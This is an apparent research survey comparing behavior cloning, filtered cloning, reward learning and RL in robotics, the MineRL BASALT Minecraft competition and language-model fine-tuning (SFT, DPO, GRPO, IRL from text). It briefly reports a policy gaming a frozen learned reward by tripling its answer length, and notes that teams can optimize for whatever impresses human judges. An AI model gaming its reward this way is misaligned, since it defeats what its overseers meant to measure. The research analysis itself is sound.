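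Repeated rounds of filtered BC do not always keep improving a policy. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) ran filtered BC for 20 rounds, adding the successes from 20 new attempts each time. The success rate rose at first and then leveled off. In *VLAW* (2026), filtered BC improved over two rounds with 50 real-world attempts per type of task. Cloning successes can make a policy more consistent on tasks it sometimes completes, but tasks it never completes add no training data.

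A learned score can get around this by finding useful parts of failed attempts. *RynnValue* (2026) trains a model to estimate how far a task has progressed at each moment of a recording. Its version of filtered BC clones only the moments followed by progress over a short window. The policy never receives the score as input or reward, so the learned model affects only the choice of data.

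## Minecraft tasks judged by people

All the comparisons so far used a score that a program could compute, either a return or a check for success. The MineRL BASALT competition, which ran in 2021 and 2022, used human judgment instead. Teams built agents for four tasks in Minecraft, an open-ended building game, and people watched videos of the agents to decide which had done better. Entries that relied heavily on hand-written rules won both years. In 2022, the two best-documented entries that learned from preferences scored slightly below a behavior cloning baseline.

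### The problem with hidden rewards

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that scoring a learner by a game's hidden reward can be a poor test of reward learning, because the game often reveals the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well. Their other example is Hopper, where an agent trained with a constant reward earns about a third of an expert's return.

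Rohin Shah, the competition's lead organizer, gave another reason in the Alignment Newsletter. Researchers often choose training settings by checking the true reward, which may make their methods look better than they would in a task that has none. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, so the game itself provides little information about which one a task requires. Making a beautiful waterfall also has no true reward that researchers could use to tune an agent.

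### Four tasks and a panel of judges

The table gives the 2022 version of the tasks, with the average length of the human demonstrations.

| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave without digging down to it | 3 min | 60 s |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 min | 84 s |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Pen in two animals of the same kind beside a village house | 5 min | 119 s |
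| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style and show it off | 12 min | 391 s |

In the last two tasks, the agent must also avoid harming the village. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ends the episode counts as its picture.

Teams could use any method, including a reward they wrote themselves, but could not extract hidden information from the simulator. The organizers supplied human demonstrations and a BC baseline. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the released 2022 demonstrations as 361 hours of play, or 26 million image-action pairs.

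For each comparison, a judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task in the same world, and picked the better one or declared a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to those used in chess, turned these verdicts into a rating x for each agent. The organizers then rescaled the ratings for each task:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. The minimum of 1 in the denominator keeps small differences from looking large when all the agents behave alike. An entry's final score is its average over the four tasks. Scores depend on which other agents took part, so they cannot be compared between years.

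### 2021: rules, inverse reinforcement learning and a discarded reward

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report these scores for the top three teams and the baseline:

| Entry | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Hand-written rules, cloned navigation | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
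| obsidian | Inverse reinforcement learning | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Imitation, learned reward discarded | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | BC | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

KAIROS trained a classifier on about 82,000 labeled images to recognize things like caves, mountains and animals. Hand-written rules then switched between a cloned navigation policy and mostly scripted actions based on the classifier's output. The team won because of the waterfall task. On the other three tasks, it averaged only 0.09 more than the baseline.

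Obsidian's entry is the best result for reward learning in either year. It used IQ-Learn, which learns a value for each action from demonstrations, and these values implicitly define both a reward and a policy. Obsidian beat the baseline on every task, but the learned reward may not be the reason, because its agent also practiced in the game and used a recurrent network, which gave it memory. On the waterfall task, memory helped the agent stay nearby and end the episode after placing the water, which often determined whether it succeeded. Memory also greatly improved BC on several of the robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, so BC with memory would have been a fairer baseline.

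NotYourRL planned to combine imitation with a reward learned from preferences. The team ran short of time and generated the preferences by rule instead of asking people. The rules ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. A model could reach that accuracy by recognizing human-looking play, without learning to recognize a waterfall or a pen. The team submitted the network it had trained by imitation alone, which scored within 0.06 of obsidian.

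Shah and colleagues say that a second round of judging might well have changed the order of the top three. The gap of about 0.8 between those three and the baseline is more reliable than their order.

### 2022: a much stronger clone

In 2022, teams could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had already learned to play Minecraft by imitation. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) gives its size as 250 million parameters and its training data as 70,000 hours of human play, with the actions inferred from video. The new baseline fine-tuned VPT on the demonstrations of each task with BC. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the results:

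| Entry | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | Hand-written rules, image recognition, cloned movement | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Retrieval from demonstrations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | BC with extra weight on rare actions, some rules | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | BC | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
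| KAIROS | Preferences, IQ-Learn and BC combined | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model from preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |
| Human 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Human 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

GoUp's agent walked around using a fine-tuned VPT policy until an image-recognition network found a suitable target, such as a cave or a flat building site. Scripts then carried out the rest of the task. For the house, they built pillars, walls and doors in a fixed order. One organizer had predicted in the comments on *BASALT*, a post about the benchmark, that heuristics would not be enough unless a team put a lot of effort into them. GoUp may have put in that much effort, since it labeled more than 25,000 images, but its agent still performed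 far below the human players.

UniTeam used VPT to find the moment in the demonstrations that most resembled the agent's current situation, then copied the actions that followed. It searched again when the two situations had diverged too far or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds of play). The method scored 0.45 above the baseline without learning a reward.

Voggite addressed a known weakness of BC, which can miss rare but essential actions. Shah and colleagues note that the 2021 baseline had learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one, presumably because placing water is such a small fraction of the recorded actions. An 84-second demonstration has about 1,680 steps. If the player places water in only one, a clone that never does so can still match the other 99.9%. Voggite gave rare actions more weight and wrote rules for what should follow them, such as climbing down to take a picture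 after pouring the water. It scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, compared with −0.23 for the baseline.

KAIROS, which had won in 2021 with a rule-based approach, tried a research method in 2022. The team trained its agent simultaneously on a reward learned from people's comparisons of the agent's videos, IQ-Learn's imitation objective, and a BC loss. It won a research prize but finished just below the baseline.

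### Why learning from preferences did not help

The two preference-based entries scored 0.04 and 0.06 below BC, differences too small to show that learning a reward made them worse. It evidently didn't help much either, but the competition's limits could explain that.

Finalists' code had to train agents for all four tasks within four days on a single, rather old graphics card. In contrast, OpenAI fine-tuned VPT with reinforcement learning (RL) for more than 230,000 hours of game time to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a task with a known reward. Human feedback was limited to ten hours. The competition's judges took about five minutes per comparison, including extra questions and a written explanation. At that pace, ten hours would provide about 117 comparisons, or 29 per task, though simpler questions would allow more.

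Exploration was another obstacle, since people can't prefer a clip of a finished animal pen if the agent never builds one. Judges declared a draw in 44% of comparisons on the pen and house tasks, versus 28% on the cave task, so even human comparisons of the final agents were often uninformative on the harder tasks.

VPT also helped cloning more directly than it helped reward learning. It gave every team a policy that could already move around the world, and BC could fine-tune that policy immediately. It included no model of what people want in each task. KAIROS had to add a reward output and train it, while KABasalt had to make VPT work with existing RL software.

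RL can improve on cloning in Minecraft when the goal is clear. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), RL inside a learned simulation of the game improved on BC agents at obtaining a diamond, and the improvement was larger for harder milestones. The 2022 results are therefore weak evidence against reward learning in general, though they do show that it was hard to benefit from reward learning on a small budget when a strong clone was already available. Measuring what the preferences contributed to KAIROS's score would require a control trained with a wrong reward, because BC and IQ-Learn also shaped the policy.

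### Results since the competition

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the 2022 entries with newer methods. The table shows success rates in percent. The agents' rates are all multiples of one-eleventh, so 27% means three worlds out of 11.

| Task | BC | KAIROS (2022) | UniTeam | GoUp | Mirror | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 27 | 27 | 64 | 36 | 82 | 95 |
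| MakeWaterfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 100 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 95 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 100 |

KAIROS again only ties with BC. Mirror, Ryu and colleagues' own method, does much better on two tasks without learning a reward or using recorded actions. A video model trained on human play generates the next few frames of what an expert would do from the agent's current position. A second network predicts which action would produce those frames, and the agent tries it. Even when the prediction is wrong, the second network can learn from what the action did. With five hours of play, Mirror outperformed the other learned methods.

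Mirror imitates videos and practices in the game, so its results suggest that practice can improve imitation without a learned reward. VIPER, an older method that uses a video model as a reward, succeeded on none of the four tasks. Neither Mirror nor VIPER had action labels, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of two ways to use a video model. Comparing VIPER with BC is less informative because BC had action labels.

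Other Minecraft tasks provide little evidence of an advantage for reward learning. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) compares retrieval, three fine-tuned VPT models and GAIL. On the "find ocean" task, all five scored between 19.8 and 20.5 on an automatic measure of how well the video matched the instruction, with standard deviations of about 1. The methods may have performed equally well, or the measure may have been too crude to detect a difference.

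Obsidian's 2021 entry appears to be the only reward-learning method that has clearly beaten a BC baseline on the BASALT tasks, and that baseline used neither VPT nor memory. BC has not really solved the tasks either. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the fine-tuned VPT agent's trouble with longer tasks partly to how little of its recent past it can see.

### What judges can and cannot see

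A success rate doesn't measure much of what the tasks require, such as whether a waterfall is beautiful. The 2022 judges answered separate questions about these qualities. For the waterfall, they compared players on the location and the picture. For the house, they considered whether its blocks and style suited the village, and whether the player had harmed the village. One judge credited a player with building a house but complained that "he failed to use the appropriate type of block." A return can include such details only if someone thought to program them in.

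The extra questions also show where an agent falls short. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but Milani and colleagues found that it did poorly on location and picture quality. In the cave task, it searched sensible areas but often failed to find a cave, perhaps because its cave detector was weak. Answers to a single question can still mislead, since a random agent does well on avoiding harm to the village because it accomplishes so little.

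Teams can optimize for human judgments, as they can for any other score, by aiming for whatever impresses the judges. The organizers accepted this for a competition but warned that in real applications, someone would have to check that the judgments reflect what matters.

Judges also cannot tell from a video what an agent is trying to achieve, or whether it has a goal at all. In 2021, KAIROS won a prize for the most human-like behavior, decided by separate comparisons, with an agent that ran largely on hand-written rules. The cloned baseline that walked up to waterfalls could have looked like an agent that wanted to photograph them, but it had only copied the common actions and missed a rare one. Even when a method learns a reward, judges rate only the resulting behavior, so KAIROS's low score in 2022 could mean that its reward model did not capture people's preferences, or that the model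 was right and the agent never learned to act on it.

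## Language models trained on selected answers or on a learned reward

As with the Minecraft tasks, no program can compute how good most of a chatbot's answers are. Developers train language models on demonstrations, selected answers and learned rewards, much as researchers train robots. In recent comparisons, cloning selected answers came close to reinforcement learning (RL) when the model kept producing new answers to select from, but it fell well short in a 2026 test that selected answers only once.

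### The same methods under other names

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that transitions are therefore deterministic and known in advance.

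| In control tasks | In language models | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (BC) | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Answers written by people or a stronger model |
| Filtered BC | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The best of several sampled answers |
| Preference-based reward learning | RL from human or AI feedback | A reward model fitted to comparisons |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | IRL from text | A reward fitted to demonstrations |

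*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) states that SFT is behavior cloning. Both use the same loss, which SFT sums over the tokens of the demonstrated answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the whole field of language-model alignment as a form of IRL.

D4RL datasets include the return of every episode, so they can be filtered by return. Answers sampled from a language model must be scored first. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. For open-ended questions, the score usually comes from a reward model fitted to preferences. If behavior cloning on the answers a reward model picked does as well as RL with the same reward model, RL was unnecessary, but the method still relied on a learned reward.

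Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is harder to place. It trains the policy π on pairs of answers to a prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_ref is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO uses the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the reward, so it needs no separate reward model. Like Contrastive Preference Learning on robot arms, it learns from the rejected examples, which filtered BC discards.

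The classical argument for practice is also weaker for text. A robot that trains in a simulator can learn to recover from its mistakes, but Swamy and colleagues note that a language model may not be able to do the same, because it cannot delete a token it has already written.

### AI feedback and the quality of the demonstrations

By early 2024, many open models had improved substantially through RL from AI feedback. Developers first fine-tuned a model on answers from a *teacher* model, then trained it on the preferences of a *critic* model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that the critic was usually stronger than the teacher. The answers in the popular ShareGPT dataset came from GPT-3.5, while the feedback typically came from GPT-4.

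The researchers tested whether the gain came from the preferences or from the better model that supplied them, using about 46,000 ShareGPT prompts and several base models. They trained one group of models with SFT on all the prompts, and another with SFT on 10% of the prompts followed by DPO on the critic's preferences for the remaining 90%. On Llama 7B, SFT on 10% of the prompts had worked nearly as well as SFT on all of them, so the smaller SFT set was not a serious handicap. An evaluator model compared each trained model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

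With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT alone, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT on answers written by the critic matched or beat the feedback pipeline on every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, adding feedback gave little or no benefit. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains seen with GPT-3.5 "virtually entirely" to using a teacher weaker than the critic.

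The setup favored feedback in two ways. The critic was also the evaluator, so DPO trained the model on the preferences of the same critic that later scored it. Each training pair included an answer from the teacher, because this worked better than the usual pairing of two of the model's own answers.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A student that clones the teacher ends up with a higher average reward than one that learns from comparisons between its own answers. Preference training reweights the answers the student already gives, whereas cloning can teach it an answer it would almost never have found. The reweighting multiplies the probability of each answer by e raised to its reward divided by β. With β at 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.4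 higher than an ordinary answer's becomes about 55 times as likely relative to it. If the student gave that answer once in a million tries before training, it would still give it only about once in 18,000 afterward.

Exploration was not the only limit, though. The base model affected win rates much more than whose answers the critic had compared. When Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B, its win rate was 45.0% with comparisons of its own answers and 47.6% with comparisons of Mistral 7B's. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with comparisons of its own answers and 68.5% with comparisons of Llama's.

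They warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People may be able to recognize an excellent answer even when they lack the time or knowledge to write one. But a strong language model can write an answer about as easily as it can judge two, so asking it for the answer makes more sense.

Later work supports part of this account. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of the preferred and rejected answers separately and found that the preferred answers mattered more. It also kept the preferred answers fixed and drew the rejected ones from the current model, which gave nearly the same results as continued SFT on the preferred answers alone.

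Swamy and colleagues prove an exact version of this for a related method with a simpler, linear loss. Training that makes the model's own samples less likely has no effect on average, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If a model gives answer A 80% of the time, training also pushes down A's probability 80% of the time. These frequent, small pushes exactly cancel the rarer, larger pushes against its other answers, leaving only the push toward the demonstrations, which is the same as SFT.

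Training on rejected answers can still help when they come from another model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by DPO on pairs in which even the preferred answers came from a model with only 3 billion. The result scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official version, whose preference data relied on much stronger models. Tülu's score on grade-school mathematics rose by 5.5 points when the preferred answers came from a model that was worse at it than Tülu. Imitating a weaker model is unlikely to explain that gain, so the contrast between better and worse answers must itself carry information. SFT on a strong model's answers is a hard baseline to beat, but it requires access to a strong model's answers.

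### Selecting correct answers or reinforcing them

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison between filtering and RL, because a program can check the answers and both methods can use the same score. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 problems. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem in a batch of 1,024.

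Their version of filtered BC, RAFT, fine-tunes the model on the correct solutions, then samples new ones from the updated model and repeats. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, also learns from the wrong solutions. It gives each solution i an advantage relative to the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here r_i is the solution's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and one of the four is correct. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

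The table shows average accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforce is a basic RL algorithm that uses the rewards directly, and PPO is a more complex one that also trains a network to predict future reward. RAFT++ is RAFT with two corrections from RL. It reweights solutions that an older version of the model generated, and it limits the size of each update.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
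|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 84% on Llama. RAFT++, the version with the two corrections, was less than one point behind GRPO. It learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 rounds. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to training on correct solutions alone, which quickly makes the model repeat a few ways of solving problems and find fewer new ones.

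They also added parts of GRPO to Reinforce one at a time. The largest gain came from dropping problems on which every solution was wrong. When the rewards are used directly, such a problem pushes the model away from four attempts without pointing it toward a better one. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation hardly helped. Much of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce therefore comes from choosing data, like the advantage of filtered BC over BC on D4RL.

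The reward in all these runs was a check of the final answer, so the results are about how to use a reliable reward. They can't show whether a reward learned from preferences is any good.

A more recent test clearly favored RL. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on at most 100 counting problems, such as filtering a range of integers and summing the rest. Chaudhry trained the filtered clone on the correct solutions among 192 samples per problem, all drawn once from the untrained model, while GRPO sampled from the current model at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry tuned the clone's settings over 27 runs and took GRPO's from earlier work. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods used the same total number of samples. The curated set contains only the mixed problems that the untrained model solved sometimes but not always.

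| Method | Easy problems | Mixed problems | Curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered BC, one round | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Filtered BC, three rounds | | | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

One round of filtering barely changed accuracy from the untrained model's 67.3%, while GRPO beat filtering by 8 to 11 points. Three rounds of filtering, each with new samples, closed about 30% of the gap on the curated problems, a gain of 3.2 points. That is not much larger than the differences of up to 2.3 points Chaudhry found when testing the same model on another machine.

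Filtering keeps few solutions to hard problems, which can explain part of GRPO's lead. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 173 of its 192 samples, while one that it solves 5% of the time contributes about 10. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but produced only 595 of its 7,961 correct solutions, and GRPO's gain was mostly on hard problems. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of solutions per problem might narrow the gap, but did not test this.

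Xiong and colleagues used thousands of times as many problems, and their version of filtering sampled from the current model in every round. The two studies are therefore compatible, since filtering can nearly match RL when it has a steady supply of new samples but can be much worse when limited to a fixed set of old ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a version of filtering that would separate these effects better. This version has the same prompts, number of samples, batch size and optimizer as GRPO, and differs only in discarding failures and using a supervised update.

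Chaudhry also ran wrong-reward controls, which are rare in this literature. GRPO scored 78.7% with the correctness reward. It scored 63.7% with a reward for any final answer in the right format, correct or not, and 47.7% with a random reward, both below the untrained model's score. Each control was a single run, but the differences are large. Unlike the many D4RL datasets on which policies do well with zero or random rewards, this task seems to require the right reward.

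GRPO made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not teach it to solve new kinds of problems. Training raised the success rate of a single sampled attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the model before GRPO solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

The benefit of new samples also depends on the model's size and the quality of the old samples. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code, either by DPO on a fixed dataset or by GRPO on new samples. GRPO's lead over DPO shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points at 14 billion. *Humanline* (2025) used a learned reward model to score answers to open-ended instructions. After a change to how the objective limits each update, training on fixed answers matched training on new ones, and for GRPO it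 was more than six times as fast. According to the paper, this does not work with every fixed dataset.

### Why learning to judge first can help

A reward model fitted to preferences contains no information beyond the preferences themselves. Sampling new answers from the policy adds none, because the same reward model scores them. It is therefore puzzling that RL on the reward model usually beats fitting the policy directly to the preferences.

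Swamy and colleagues formalize the puzzle. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and people prefer A 80% of the time. Direct fitting uses the policy's log-probabilities as rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A then wins with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)), so the best fit is a policy that gives A 80% of the time.

The two-stage method first fits a reward. Since A wins four times as often as B, its reward must be higher by log 4, or about 1.39. The method then finds the policy with the highest sum of average reward and entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. That policy gives each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. A is therefore four times as likely as B, so the policy again gives A 80% of the time.

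Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same set of rewards and both training stages find the true optimum. A version with a reference model, as in DPO, also requires that the network be able to represent the best possible policy.

Swamy and colleagues tested this result on summaries of online posts, using human preferences, and found that real training did not match it. They trained one policy by DPO directly on the preferences. For a second policy, they first trained a reward model on the same data and from the same starting model, with one extra layer to output a score. The second policy then wrote 25 summaries per post, and DPO trained it on the pair that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both policies used the same optimizer settings and number of updates. GPT-4o judged the results,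 and the policy trained with the reward model won clearly. In further runs with different amounts of preference data, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points.

The separate reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a policy whose log-probabilities served as the reward, even though both started from the same network and saw the same data. Other possible explanations for the reward models' advantage did not hold up well. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made optimization easier. The advantage also remained when all the training summaries came from a single policy, so more varied data does not seem to explain it.

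Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging is easier to learn than generating. In their maze example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will be close to right before a directly fitted policy is. RL then only has to search policies that are best for some simple reward, which excludes most of the policies that direct fitting has to consider. The same argument has long been made for IRL over behavior cloning.

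The hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating, and they tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, producing a summary is about as simple as judging one. The reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- **Scoring by word overlap.** The score counted how many words of a summary appeared, in order, in one that a person had written. A judge would have to know that person's summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The reward model gave no improvement, although further direct training still raised the score slightly.

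These results fit the hypothesis but do not prove it, because each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries, for example, also limit how much one method can outperform another. The experiments also compare two ways of learning from preferences, neither of which is filtered BC. Cloning only the highest-ranked of the 25 summaries would have shown whether the gain required the rejected ones.

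For summaries, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples about as well as one of the same size as the policy. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that size mattered a great deal for judging mathematics. Training a 32-billion-parameter judge raised its accuracy by 10%, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge hardly changed it. Rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with the small trained judge worked no better than using an untrained one. Checking a mathematical answer may require much of the ability needed to find it. As in the experiments with GPT-4, some of the apparent benefit of learning from rewards can come from access to a stronger model.

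### Inferring a reward from written demonstrations

IRL can also work on text by inferring a reward from the same demonstrations that SFT copies. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) infers this reward without training a new network. The reward for an answer is the natural log of a ratio: the answer's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the original model. An answer that fine-tuning made four times as likely has a reward of 1.39. PPO then trains the fine-tuned model on new answers scored with this reward.

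*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) adapts adversarial imitation, the approach behind GAIL. The classifier that supplies the reward receives only eight features of an answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and a larger language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. Despite the title, language models wrote the demonstrations. In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote answers for adults and for children.

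The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which another language model preferred each trained model to its original version. All columns except the second use 4,000 demonstrations. The last row uses the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings instead of the learned reward.

| Training | Qwen | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma | Qwen, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
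| SFT | 79.0 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| Learned reward only | 72.1 | 64.6 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| SFT, then learned reward | 85.8 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| SFT, then average rating | 73.8 | | 75.9 | |

In the main Qwen experiment, SFT beat training with the learned reward alone, but SFT followed by the learned reward worked best. With 500 demonstrations, the learned reward alone beat SFT, much as GAIL beat BC when demonstrations were scarce. SFT followed by the learned reward beat SFT alone in all four settings.

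It is less clear that the improvement comes from the inferred reward, because the ratings give it information that SFT never receives. The last row of the table helps separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of learning a reward. The learned reward beat the plain ratings by 12 points on Qwen, so learning how the demonstrations balanced the features helped there, but it lost to them by 14 points on Gemma.

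The reward also failed when Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating it. Demonstrations tended to be longer than the original model's answers, so the classifier learned to favor longer answers. When the researchers froze the classifier and continued training the fine-tuned Qwen model, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier then ranked a demonstration above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time, and the win rate fell to 58.1%, far below SFT's. With regular updates, answers stayed near 648 tokens. This resembles the frozen rewards on HalfCheetah, which worked for the policy they were trained alongside but failed for new ones.

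Removing length from the features fixed most of the problem. Training with the frozen reward then reached 83.7% after SFT and 83.2% without it, both above SFT alone. The choice of reward features mattered more here than whether the model had first cloned the demonstrations.

A learned reward can also be tested without training a policy on it. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better answer from pairs where the better one is known. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) found that, on the parts that test language understanding and generation, a reward trained by IRL was more accurate than the log-probabilities of the SFT model it started from. It was also more accurate than SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers. However, the dataset contained only demonstrations, so the study had to construct synthetic preferences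 to train the reward, and the improvement cannot be credited to the demonstrations alone.

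## What demonstrated behavior reveals about the reward behind it

Many rewards usually explain the same demonstrations equally well. Under one of the most common models in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), behavior cloning (BC) already provides one of these rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this fact to work out when a recovered reward gives more information than a clone does.

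### A reward from a cloned policy

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes a demonstrator who favors better actions but doesn't always take the best one. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its reward r plus the discounted value v of what follows:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a) + \gamma v(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{r(s,b) + \gamma v(s,b)}}$$

Here v(s, a) is the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. IRL is the problem of finding r given π.

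Once BC has estimated π, setting r(s, a) to log π(a | s) and v to zero gives a solution with no further work. In each state, the exponentials of these rewards are the action probabilities, which add up to 1. V is therefore log 1 = 0, consistent with setting v to zero, and the formula gives back π.

Suppose a demonstrator in a given state takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, and behavior cloning (BC) learns these probabilities. Using their logs as rewards gives log 0.8 = −0.22 for the first action and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the second. Reinforcement learning (RL) with the matching entropy bonus would recover the clone from these rewards, because exponentiating them gives 0.8 and 0.2 again. A researcher could therefore call the clone's log-probabilities a learned reward, train a policy on them and get the same benchmark score as BC.

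Every other solution is closely related to this one. Take any reward r′ that fits the same policy, with values V′. Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and rearranging gives

$$r'(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V'(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V'(s')]$$

The last two terms are a bonus for the current state minus the discounted bonus for the next one, a change known as shaping. Conversely, any bounded function of the state can replace V′, because it adds the same amount to the total for every action in a state and so does not change the probabilities.

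### Enough to rank policies

In the one-state example, shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards. Adding 1.61 gives rewards of 1.39 and 0. The next table shows the discounted returns of three policies under the original and shifted rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Rewards −0.22 and −1.61 | Rewards 1.39 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | −2.2 | 13.9 |
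| The demonstrator's 80/20 mix | −5.0 | 11.1 |
| Always the second action | −16.1 | 0 |

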